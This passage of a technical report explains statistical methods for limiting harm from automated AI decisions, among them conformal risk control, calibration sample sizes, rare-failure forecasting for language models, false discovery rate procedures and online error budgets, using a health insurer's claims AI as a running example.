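| 9 (CRC) | 500 | 160 | 46% | 7% | 560,000 |
| 4 (95% confidence) | 250 | 113 | 3% | 0.1% | 440,000 |

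Moving from nine errors to four sends another 120,000 claims a year to people. At 15 minutes a claim, reviewing them takes 20 people. The change also reduces the insurer's chance of exceeding its budget from nearly one in two to about one in thirty.

The 95% is the probability that the insurer's calibration set gives an acceptable threshold. If the insurer draws a set that doesn't, the rate stays too high for every claim until it recalibrates. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, so the actual total can exceed 500 by chance when the true rate is just below the limit.

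The choice of statistical formula matters a great deal when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, depends on the range of the losses and not on how rare they are. With 20,000 claims and 95% confidence, it adds about 0.0087 to the observed rate. That is 17 times the insurer's entire limit, so the insurer could not automate any claims even if it had seen no errors. In simulations by Bai and Jin with 1,000 calibration cases and limits from 0.05 to 0.5, methods based on such inequalities met the limits but automated far fewer cases than SCoRE.

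Learn Then Test can also certify the error rate among automated cases, which is harder. It tests several candidate thresholds and must allow for the chance that one passes by luck. In Chen and Li's example, there are ten thresholds, a permitted error rate of 10% and 90% confidence. Even with no errors, a threshold can pass only if at least 44 answers fall below it, because 0.9⁴⁴ is the first power of 0.9 smaller than 0.1/10. On Omni-MATH, their method certified a threshold in only 3 of 72 attempts, all with a permitted error rate of 30%.

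An expected total is a reasonable target when many deployers calibrate separately, because good and bad calibrations largely cancel out. If twenty insurers each calibrate on their own 20,000 claims, the standard deviation of their combined total is about 710. If all twenty use a threshold that one vendor set from a single calibration set, the standard deviation is about 3,200. A single insurer with a firm limit, or a vendor that sets the threshold for a whole market, has a much stronger reason to use the high-probability guarantee.

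### When more caution can increase the loss

CRC requires that sending a case to a person never increases the loss. This is false for an insurer whose reviewers make mistakes. If the AI would correctly pay a claim and a reviewer would wrongly deny it, lowering the threshold can raise the loss on that claim from 0 to 1. CRC therefore can't directly limit the combined errors of the AI and its reviewers, which is the better target according to earlier sections. A delay that adds 0.01 to the loss on each referred claim causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

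Losses that can rise as the setting becomes more cautious are called *non-monotone*, and they break the second step of the proof. CRC's setting is still at least as cautious as the ideal one, but its loss may now be higher. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the deployer chose.

Aldirawi and colleagues analyse the counterexample. Suppose the system has many settings, and at all but the most cautious one the loss is 1 with probability p, independently for each case and setting. The most cautious setting has no loss. CRC takes the first setting that looks acceptable on the calibration data. If q is the probability that one bad setting looks acceptable by luck, and there are m bad settings, the expected loss is

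p × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ].

With 100 calibration cases, a limit of 10% and a true loss of 20%, the probability q that a bad setting looks acceptable is about 0.0023. If there are ten bad settings, CRC will almost always reject them all, and the expected loss is about 0.5%. With 1,000 bad settings, it will probably accept one, and the expected loss is about 18%. With a monotone loss, a setting can look acceptable only if every more cautious setting does too. CRC can then choose a bad setting only if the most cautious bad setting also looks acceptable, so adding settings doesn't create more chances for a lucky result.

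One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest loss the case would have at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss never rises with caution, so the guarantee holds again. But this can be very conservative. If the insurer's reviewers wrongly deny 2% of claims, each of those claims gets a loss of 1 at every threshold, so the average loss can't fall below 2% and no threshold would meet a limit of 0.05%. That result is correct here, since earlier calculations showed that no threshold could bring the combined total down to 500 with such reviewers.

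Two papers from 2026 keep the original loss and work out how far the expected loss can exceed the limit. Aldirawi and colleagues assume independent cases, m possible settings, and a final setting whose average loss is within the limit. They prove that CRC's expected loss is then at most α + D, where, for losses between 0 and 1,

D = √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))).

The deployer can restore the original limit by running CRC with α − D instead of α, provided the final setting also meets this stricter limit. The excess grows slowly with the number of settings. Its general form is √(log m/n), and Aldirawi and colleagues show that no analysis of the CRC rule could improve on this form without further assumptions.

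The formula is little use for rare errors, though. With 20,000 calibration claims and 100 possible thresholds, D is about 0.0126, or 25 times the insurer's limit. The insurer would need more than 12 million labelled claims before α − D rose above zero. The formula has the same weakness as before because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Aldirawi and colleagues also derive a version that accounts for how much the losses vary, which should help when almost all of them are zero.

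They tested the adjustment on a program that detects objects in photographs, with a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists of detections. The limit was 0.33, and they repeated the test on 3,000 random divisions of the images. Standard CRC exceeded the limit in about 48% of divisions, and the adjusted version in about 1%. Replacing each loss with its largest later value also kept failures low, at about 2%, but produced lists of 12.6 objects on average, compared with 8.7 for the adjusted version and 5.1 for standard CRC. The 48% is weaker evidence against standard CRC than it looks, because its average loss was close to the limit, and a method that controls only the average will exceed its limit in nearly half of all trials even when the loss is monotone.

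Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead bases the guarantee on how much the chosen setting changes when one case is added or removed. Suppose an ideal method that sees all n + 1 cases keeps the expected loss below α − β. If the change in setting makes the real method's expected loss differ from the ideal method's by at most β, the real method keeps it below α. For monotone losses β is zero, which gives the original guarantee.

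Angelopoulos applies this to a limit on selective risk, which is also non-monotone because sending a correct decision to a person raises the error rate among the decisions that stay automated. The selective risk can exceed its limit α by at most 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the most places the threshold can move in the ranking when one case is left out. Angelopoulos expects K to be small if the model ranks its errors reasonably well.

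That may not hold when errors are very rare. Suppose the insurer limits its selective risk to 0.1%, and claims near the threshold have a 0.3% chance of wrongful denial. Removing one error from the calibration set lets the threshold rise until the added claims bring the risk back to the limit, which takes about 1/(0.003 − 0.001), or 500 claims. The permitted excess is then about 5%, fifty times the limit.

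## How much labelled data a small harm budget requires

Rare errors also limit ordinary conformal risk control, in which more caution never increases the loss. The insurer's 20,000 calibration claims are enough for a budget of 500 wrongful denials a year, but would be too few for a budget of 10, even if the AI had made no mistakes on them.

### The smallest usable calibration set

CRC counts the new case at the largest possible loss. If losses go up to 1, B is the harm budget and m is the number of decisions, the insurer may use a threshold only if

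(calibration losses at or below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ B/m.

The left side can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), its value when the calibration losses are zero. The insurer can therefore automate nothing unless 1/(n + 1) ≤ B/m, which rearranges to

n ≥ m/B − 1.

The table applies this to a million claims, assuming each label takes 15 minutes. The last column is for a risk score with an AUROC of 0.9 and a threshold that uses up the budget exactly.

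| Harm budget | Calibration claims needed | Reviewer-years to label them | Claims automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,999 | 0.3 | 560,000 |
| 50 | 19,999 | 3.3 | 220,000 |
| 10 | 99,999 | 17 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 167 | 28,000 |

To automate 28,000 claims with a budget of 1, the insurer would have to label about as many claims as it receives in a year. If no threshold qualifies, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the most cautious setting, which here sends every claim to a person. With 20,000 labels, no threshold qualifies if the budget is below about 50.

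The minimum number of labels doesn't give the insurer a dependable threshold. With 1,999 labels and a budget of 500 wrongful denials, the rule permits no errors in the calibration data, so the threshold lies just below the lowest-scoring error. The expected number of wrongful denials is 500, but the standard deviation is also about 500, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about 14%. With 20,000 labels, that chance is about 0.5%.

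### Why a better risk score doesn't remove the limit

Suppose an insurer has 20,001 claims, of which its AI would wrongly deny exactly one. The insurer shuffles the claims and labels the first 20,000 as a calibration set. There is a 1 in 20,001 chance that the claim left over is the one the AI would wrongly deny. In that case the calibration set contains no wrongful denials, so an insurer that automates whenever it finds none would wrongly deny the last claim. At that rate, a million claims would produce about 50 wrongful denials.

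A good risk score might have rated the bad claim as high-risk and sent it to a person. But an insurer can't tell from a calibration set with no errors whether its score would have caught that claim, so trusting the score means making an untested assumption about the AI's errors. Bai and Jin prove their guarantee for any score, so it has to cover scores that would miss the claim.

The insurer can partly avoid the limit by selecting claims at random. With a budget of 10, it could set the threshold as if the budget were 50, then automate a random one in five of the claims that qualify. This lowers the expected total harm to 10 without any new assumption. But with an AUROC of 0.9, it would automate only about 40,000 claims, less than half the number in the table.

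### Rare groups and rare events

A calibration set is more likely to have too few labels when the harm concerns a small group. For the separate budget of 10 for kidney patients' 20,000 claims, the insurer needs 20,000/10 − 1, or 1,999, labelled kidney claims, about five times as many as its calibration set contains. It could label 100,000 random claims to find enough, or label 1,999 drawn at random from the kidney claims alone, about a fiftieth as many. The second option works only if the files show which claims come from kidney patients.

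A group is often defined by an outcome that nobody knows yet. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied a system that decides which lung cancer patients a hospital can clear without human review. The harmful error is to clear a patient who dies within two years. One rule they tested uses a separate threshold for patients who die within that time and limits the share of them that it misses to α.

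This rule can release a patient only if the calibration set contains at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 patients who died, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At α = 10%, that minimum is nine. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, so the rule cannot exclude death for any patient and releases nobody.

Li and colleagues had data on 123 patients, 28 of whom had died. They randomly divided the patients into groups of 31 for adjusting the scores, 31 for calibration and 61 for testing. The calibration group contained 7.1 deaths on average, and it had fewer than nine in 76.6% of 1,000 random divisions. On average, the rule sent about 95% of test patients to human review. It cleared only 2% of the patients who died, mainly because it cleared very few patients at all.

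With a larger calibration group of 61 patients, only 1% of divisions had too few deaths, but the rule still sent 85% of patients to review. This also left only 31 patients, about seven of whom died, for checking whether the rule was safe. The few deaths available had to be split between adjustment, calibration and testing.

### Lower loss ceilings, oversampling and pooling

A deployer who can't label more cases can add an assumption instead, such as a smaller maximum loss per decision. If no automated decision can have a loss above c, the minimum number of labels becomes cm/B − 1. An insurer that automates only routine blood tests, with a loss of 0.02 each, needs 1,999 labels for a severity budget of 10, instead of 99,999.

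The saving is smaller than it looks, because a severity budget of 10 permits 500 wrongly refused blood tests, and a budget of 500 ordinary errors also requires at least 1,999 labelled examples. The ceiling on loss must also be correct. If the AI can misread a cancer drug request as a blood test request, the largest possible loss is still 1.

A second option, called *importance sampling*, is to label suspicious cases more often than others and then correct for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a language model answers a given request harmfully. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates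 matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The correction works only if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. Likewise, the insurer's correction works only if every claim has some chance of being labelled. Suppose 500,000 of last year's claims fall below a possible threshold, and the AI wrongly denied 100 of them. A second check marks 10,000 of the 500,000 as suspicious, including 90 of the 100 errors.

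- If the insurer labels 20,000 of the claims at random, it finds about four errors and counts each one 25 times. The standard deviation of its estimate is about 49.
- If it labels all the suspicious claims and 10,000 of the others, it counts each error among the others 49 times. The standard deviation falls to about 22.

Oversampling thus gives a better estimate of the total, but it leaves the insurer with 10,000 labels for the unsuspicious claims instead of about 19,600. Even if the insurer finds no errors among them, the reasoning behind CRC gives an upper bound of 490,000/10,001, or about 49, expected errors in that group. To get a lower bound, the insurer must assume that its second check rarely misses an error.

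Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggest oversampling to find failures that occur once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure. They warn that oversampling may still miss failures that come with a model's new abilities, if old conversations don't bring them out.

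The probability of a rare failure can also be estimated in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of prompts exceeds a moderate level of severity, then what share of those exceeds a higher level, and multiplies the shares. Three stages of 10% each give a probability of 1 in 1,000. The researchers used this method to measure the probability of extremely long answers from twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts were artificially generated, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities don't estimate how often a failure occurs in real use. Similarly, an insurer that tested its AI on invented claims couldn't use the results to estimate how often it fails on real ones.

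The insurer could also combine several years of labels. At 20,000 labels a year, it would have enough for a budget of 10 after five years. It could run its current AI on all the old files, so the labels would still be usable after the AI is updated. But it must assume that the claims and the rules for deciding them stayed the same. Spreading the budget over five years doesn't help, because the number of decisions grows in the same proportion.

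Williams and colleagues tested a similar use of old data at OpenAI. They had new models respond to conversations from earlier deployments, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An error of that size could still mean 1,250 wrongful denials when 500 were expected.

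They had drawn conversations from a long period to broaden coverage and allow for seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent data might have predicted better. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one deployment than between successive ones, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Pooling five years of claims could therefore give the insurer a precise estimate of an error rate that no longer applies.

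### Extrapolating from near misses

Cases where the AI nearly made a harmful error also carry information, and a calibration set may contain many of them. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use this idea to forecast floods. Ordinary conformal prediction gives an infinitely wide forecast when the permitted error rate is below 1/(n + 1), the same limit as before. Pasche et al. instead fit a curve to the largest past forecast errors and extend it to errors larger than any observed. This makes the guarantee approximate. Because the curve can underestimate the extremes, they use the upper end of a confidence interval.

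Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses in language models. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a p of 1% even if the model answers it safely the first time.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
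3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the fraction of all queries that would score higher, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest query.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of many random quantities tends towards one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type but don't prove it applies.

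In an invented example, the riskiest of 900 test queries has a score of −1.5, which corresponds to a p of about 1%. If the fitted line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast score for the riskiest of 90,000 queries is −0.5, or a p of about 19%. A behaviour that the test would probably have missed is now fairly likely for at least one user's query.

In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, seeking information about dangerous substances. The researchers used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the worst-query forecasts, including those from samples as small as 100 queries, 72% were that close. The method underestimated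 the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a harm budget. The riskiest query is also a poor guide to the total, since many queries with a low p can together do more harm than one with a high p. Jones and colleagues came closer to estimating a total when they forecast the fraction of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about six. If the insurer's forecast of 500 wrongful denials were too low by that factor, the true number would be about 3,000.

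These experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now old. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the extrapolation never exceeded a factor of 1,000.

A later test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) was less favourable. It applied the method to eleven newer open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, and larger models were no more predictable. These ratios are worst cases from only 44 test prompts, far fewer than 900. For some other measures, such as answer length, the forecasts were too high on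 average.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the most serious underestimates to rare kinds of input missing from the test set. Suppose one claim in 100,000 concerns a treatment that the AI always wrongly denies. The insurer can expect ten such claims a year, enough to use up a budget of 10. But there is an 82% chance that its 20,000 calibration claims include none. If the AI handles all other claims well, there will also be no near misses to extrapolate from, and no forecasting method can make up for the missing cases.

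To remedy this, they train the model until its failures follow the line. In an artificial task where a small model had to guard a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version, tested on the toxic prompts, reduced it by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained was small by current standards, and an insurer that rents its AI may be unable to retrain it.

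The insurer could still run each calibration claim many times and extrapolate from the claims that the AI sometimes wrongly denies. A forecast above the budget would be a good reason to automate less, but one below it is much weaker evidence, because repeated runs can all give the same wrong answer.

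## False discovery rate: limiting the share of wrong actions

The insurer's harm budget limits how many people its AI may injure. Statisticians who run many tests at once usually limit the share of their findings that are false instead. For AI decisions, the *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected fraction of wrong actions among all actions taken in a batch, with the fraction counted as zero if no actions are taken. Several recent methods for deciding which AI outputs to trust limit the FDR, and it suits some tasks well. But limiting the FDR does not limit total harm, because an AI that takes more actions is allowed more mistakes.

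### P-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a statement that the tester rejects only on strong evidence. For a deployer, the null hypothesis about a case can be "acting on this case would be a mistake". A *p-value* is a number from 0 to 1 that summarises the evidence, with smaller values being stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is c or less is at most c. So if acting on a case would be a mistake, a valid p-value for that case has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower. If the p-value is above the chosen cut-off, the tester concludes nothing, and a deployer would leave the case to a person.

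Suppose a deployer has ten cases with the p-values in the table below and acts whenever the p-value is at most 0.05. It would act on six of them. If it applied the same cut-off to 10,000 cases in which acting would be a mistake, it could expect to act on as many as 500, even though the cut-off looks strict for a single case.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the cut-off by the number of cases, which gives 0.005 here. The probability of even one wrong action is then at most 5%, but the deployer acts on only two cases. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, published in 1995, is less strict:

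1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with α × k/m, where α is the permitted FDR.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its cut-off, and act on the k cases with the smallest p-values.

| Rank | P-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off at 5% | Benjamini–Hochberg acts? | Bonferroni acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
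| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.015 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.050 | no | no |

At a cut-off of 0.025, ten cases produce at most 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 wrong actions on average, even if acting would be a mistake in all ten. The deployer takes five actions, so 0.25 is 5% of the actions taken. If it took only two, 0.25 would be 12.5%, so the cut-off would have to be lower.

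The idea of measuring false findings as a fraction of all findings is older than the procedure. *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013) traces the idea to the statistician Eklund in the 1960s.

### Turning a prediction into a p-value

P-values usually come from a mathematical model of the data. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, calculate them from past cases with known outcomes instead, so their method works with any prediction program. For the insurer, the null hypothesis is that the AI would wrongly deny the claim, and the *conformal p-value* is

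p = (1 + number of calibration errors with a risk score at or below the new claim's) / (n + 1).

If five of the wrongful denials in the calibration set have lower scores than the new claim, p is 6/20,001, or about 0.0003. The insurer calculates a p-value for each claim in the batch and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to them. Jin and Candès prove that this keeps the FDR at or below α if the calibration claims and new claims are exchangeable. The p-values depend on each other because they all use the same calibration set, but they tend to be too high or too low together, and the procedure still controls the FDR under that kind of dependence.

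A conformal p-value guarantees that the probability that a claim is an error *and* has a p-value of t or less is at most t. This is easy to misread. Only about 200 of the insurer's 20,000 calibration claims are errors, so no claim can have a p-value above 201/20,001, or about 0.01. Someone used to a cut-off of 0.05 would find the evidence convincing for every claim, including those the AI would wrongly deny.

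Jin and Candès tested the method on 41,127 molecules, about 3% of which were active against HIV. They first tried the simpler approach of flagging a molecule when ordinary conformal prediction, at 90% confidence, left "active" as the only possible answer. About 80% of the flagged molecules were inactive. The predictions were right for 90% of all molecules, but nearly all the molecules were inactive, and the mistakes were concentrated among the few flagged as active. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% of the flagged molecules were inactive.

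With conformal p-values and an FDR limit of 10%, 9.6% of the selected molecules were inactive, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. But the method selected only 26.5 of about 8,000 molecules on average and found 8% of the active ones. At a limit of 50%, it selected 240 molecules and found 41% of the active ones.

### E-values and selective deployment risk

Under other kinds of dependence, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's FDR can exceed its limit by a factor of up to roughly the logarithm of the number of tests, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). For a million tests that factor is about 14, so with a 5% limit the FDR could be as high as about 70%.

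Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, avoid this problem by measuring evidence with *e-values*, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, compare an e-value to the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to profit and, by Markov's inequality, has at most a 5% chance of ending with $20 or more. A high e-value, like a low p-value, is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

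Wang and Ramdas's *e-BH* procedure ranks m cases by e-value and acts on the top k, where k is the largest number for which the kth e-value is at least m/(αk) and α is the limit on the false discovery rate. With ten cases and a limit of 5%, acting on one case requires an e-value of at least 200, while acting on five requires at least 40 for each.

Because it protects against dependence, e-BH can select fewer cases. One standard formula converts a p-value p into the e-value 1/√p − 1. It turns the smallest of the ten p-values, 0.001, into about 31, and e-BH then selects none of the ten cases. Wang and Ramdas therefore see little benefit in e-BH when the only e-values available are converted p-values. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the procedure's actual FDR is often far below the limit, so it misses cases it could have selected.

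Bai and Jin use e-values to extend the FDR to graded losses. Their *selective deployment risk* is the expected value of

(sum of the losses on automated cases) / (number of automated cases),

again counted as zero if there are none. With losses of 0 and 1 it equals the FDR, and in a large batch it is close to the selective risk. The method gives each case an e-value E such that L × E averages at most 1, where L is the case's unknown loss. The proof that e-BH then keeps the selective deployment risk below α is short:

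1. If e-BH selects R cases, each of them has an e-value of at least m/(αR).
2. Rearranging, 1/R is at most αE/m for each selected case. Its contribution to the average loss, L/R, is therefore at most α × L × E/m.
3. The average of L × E is at most 1 for every case, so the expected contributions of all m cases add up to at most α.

No step assumes anything about how the e-values are related.

Bai and Jin compute the e-values by adding up the calibration losses below a threshold, adding the largest possible loss for the new case, and dividing n + 1 by the total. Suppose 600,000 of the insurer's million claims and 11 of the calibration errors fall below a threshold. Each of those claims gets an e-value of 20,001/12, or about 1,667. With a limit of 0.1%, e-BH requires an e-value of at least 1,000,000/(0.001 × 600,000), which is also about 1,667, and all 600,000 claims just qualify.

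In simulations, this method stayed well below its limit. Bai and Jin recovered most of the difference by dividing the e-values by random numbers between 0 and 1, which increases the number of selections without breaking the guarantee. But if each claim gets its own random number, two identical claims can be treated differently, so an insurer would find it easier to defend using one number for the whole batch.

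### How the total grows under an FDR limit

With an FDR limit of 5%, an AI that takes 1,000 actions may make about 50 mistakes, and one that takes 100,000 may make about 5,000. As with selective risk, a better risk score can increase the total number of mistakes. If the insurer held the FDR among automated claims at 0.1%, raising the score's AUROC from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the AI's wrongful denials from about 590 to about 970.

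A deployer can also meet an FDR limit by *dilution*, which means adding easy actions to hard ones. Suppose an AI acts on 1,000 hard cases with an FDR limit of 5%, so about 50 of the actions may be wrong. If the deployer adds 9,000 cases in which the right action is certain, the limit permits about 500 wrong actions among 10,000. All 500 can fall on the hard cases, so half of the people with hard cases could be wronged while the FDR stays at 5%.

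This can happen without anyone intending it, because the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure loosens its cut-offs automatically. If 90 cases with p-values near zero join the ten in the table, the cut-off for the sixth of the original cases rises from 0.030 to 0.048. That case has a p-value of 0.045, so it fails in the original batch and passes in the larger one.

Paying a claim can never be a harmful error, so the claims the insurer's AI pays dilute its FDR. If the AI pays 900,000 claims and denies 100,000, an FDR limit of 0.1% on all its decisions permits 1,000 wrongful denials, or 1% of the denials. The insurer could remove this dilution by counting only denials as actions, but the AI could still issue any number of denials, and the permitted number of wrongful denials would grow with the total.

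Another weakness is that the FDR averages over batches rather than actions. Suppose an AI takes ten actions a day, all correct, on 19 days out of 20. On the other day, a fault makes it take 100,000 actions, all wrong. The average daily share of wrong actions is 5%, but 99.8% of its actions over the 20 days are wrong.

As with selective risk, a deployer can still limit the expected number of wrong actions by capping the number of actions. The limit is the cap multiplied by the permitted FDR.

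### When a share is the right target

Limiting the share of wrong actions makes sense when each action has its own cost and benefit, and both fall to the same party. Suppose a laboratory is choosing which of Jin and Candès's molecules to test, where each test costs $1,000 and each active molecule is worth $10,000. At an FDR limit of 10%, the laboratory tests 26.5 molecules on average, about 24 of them active, and gains about $213,000. At 50%, it tests 240, about 121 of them active, and gains about $970,000, even though the number of wasted tests rises from about 3 to about 119. A fixed cap on wasted tests would have stopped the laboratory from running worthwhile tests.

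Jin and Candès say that counting errors is reasonable if each selected candidate costs about the same. Bai and Jin's version covers unequal costs. In their drug experiments, the loss from selecting an inactive compound depended on how hard it was to make, so the method limited the average waste per selected compound.

By contrast, a patient whose valid insurance claim is refused gains nothing from the thousands of claims that the AI decided correctly, so those decisions can't compensate for the error. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) similarly recommends FDR control for exploratory screening, such as drug discovery, and controlling the probability of making any error for highly risk-sensitive uses, such as diagnosing disease.

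In some uses, errors can harm either the organization or the people it makes decisions about. An employer that shortlists applicants for interview bears most of the harm from a poor shortlist, so it can reasonably limit the share of unqualified people on it. Jin and Candès suggest that an employer concerned about fairness could instead limit the share of qualified people among those it screens out. But applicants bear the harm from those errors. If a large employer screens out 100,000 people and 5% of them are qualified, 5,000 qualified people lose their chance of an interview.

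### Procedures that limit the number of errors

Some multiple-testing methods limit the number of wrong actions rather than their share. The simplest controls the *per-family error rate*, which is the expected number of wrong actions. To keep it at or below B over m cases, the deployer acts on a case only when its p-value is at most B/m. Each case then adds at most B/m to the expected number of wrong actions, even if the cases are dependent. For the insurer, B/m is 0.0005. With conformal p-values, the insurer would automate exactly the same claims under this rule as under conformal risk control.

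A deployer may care more about the probability of a year with many errors. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) shows that acting only when the p-value is at most kα/m limits the probability of k or more errors to α. The expected number of errors is then at most kα, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most kα/k = α.

To keep the chance of more than 500 wrongful denials to at most 5%, the insurer would set k to 501. The cut-off would be 501 × 0.05/1,000,000, or about 0.000025, and the expected number of wrongful denials would be at most about 25. But with 20,000 calibration claims, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20,001, or about 0.00005, so the insurer could not automate anything. It would need about 40,000 labelled claims to automate even the claims that score below every known error. The earlier rule, which permitted four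 calibration errors, needed only 20,000 labelled claims and had about a 3% chance of exceeding 500 wrongful denials, but it assumed that claims were independent.

Lehmann and Romano show that raising this single cut-off requires an assumption about dependence between the p-values. In their worst case, k randomly chosen cases share one p-value, so the deployer acts on all k or none. An AI that misreads one clause of the policy in the same way in 501 claims would behave much like this. Lehmann and Romano also offer a modest improvement that sorts the p-values and relaxes the cut-off after the first k.

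The table compares the rules on the ten p-values.

| Rule | What it limits | Cut-off used | Cases selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-family control | expected number of errors, at most 0.5 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | expected share of errors, at most 5% | 0.025 | 5 |
| Lehmann and Romano, k = 2 | probability of two or more errors, at most 5% | 0.01 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | probability of any error, at most 5% | 0.005 | 2 |

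Limiting the expected number of errors is not always the most permissive choice. Its cut-off, B/m, gets tighter as the number of cases grows, while the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off stays the same if the fraction of cases selected does. With ten million cases and half an error permitted, the per-family cut-off would be 0.00000005.

Other methods limit the *realised* fraction of wrong actions, for example by keeping the probability that it exceeds 10% to at most 5%. This is closely related to limiting the number of errors. As *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* explains, the fraction exceeds 10% among 50 actions only if at least six are wrong, so the number of errors allowed grows with the number of actions. A deployer can therefore limit the actual total by also capping its number of actions. If the insurer automated at most 500,000 claims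 and was 95% confident that no more than 0.1% were wrongful denials, it could be 95% confident of staying within its budget.

Hemerik also describes methods that give a bound for every possible subset of cases, with a high probability that all the bounds are correct at once. A deployer could then look separately at its hard cases, even if it chose them after seeing the data. This helps guard against dilution, because good results on 9,000 easy cases can't hide a poor result on the other 1,000.

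### Decisions that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs every p-value in the batch before it selects any case. An insurer can't hold January's claims until December, so it needs a rule for deciding each claim when it arrives.

*Alpha-spending* divides a fixed allowance of errors, B, among all future cases. The deployer chooses cut-offs that add up to B, so the expected number of errors never exceeds B, however many cases arrive. Suppose the insurer permits 500 wrongful denials over its whole future, allotting 250 to the first year and half the previous year's number to each later year. At a million claims a year, the cut-off starts at 0.00025. By the fourth year it is about 0.00003, which is lower than the smallest possible p-value, so the insurer must stop automating unless it has labelled more claims. Any other schedule has the same problem, because infinitely many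 cut-offs can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero.

The insurer's budget is annual, so it can use the same cut-off of 0.0005 every year. Its expected total is then 500 a year and 5,000 over a decade.

*Alpha-investing* lets a tester earn new allowance. In the version that Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, describes, the tester starts with a small allowance, W₀, spends part of it on each test, and receives α − W₀ for each discovery, which here means each time the p-value passes. A method called LORD sets the cut-off for test t at

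α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t−τ) over all earlier discovery times τ).

The numbers γ₁, γ₂ and so on add up to 1 and determine how quickly the tester uses up each portion of the error budget. With α at 0.05 and W₀ at 0.005, Sargsyan's example starts with a cut-off of 0.00027. The first p-value, 0.00009, is below the cut-off, so the next cut-off rises to 0.00247. The second p-value, 0.048, would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails this one, and the cut-off drops to 0.00057.

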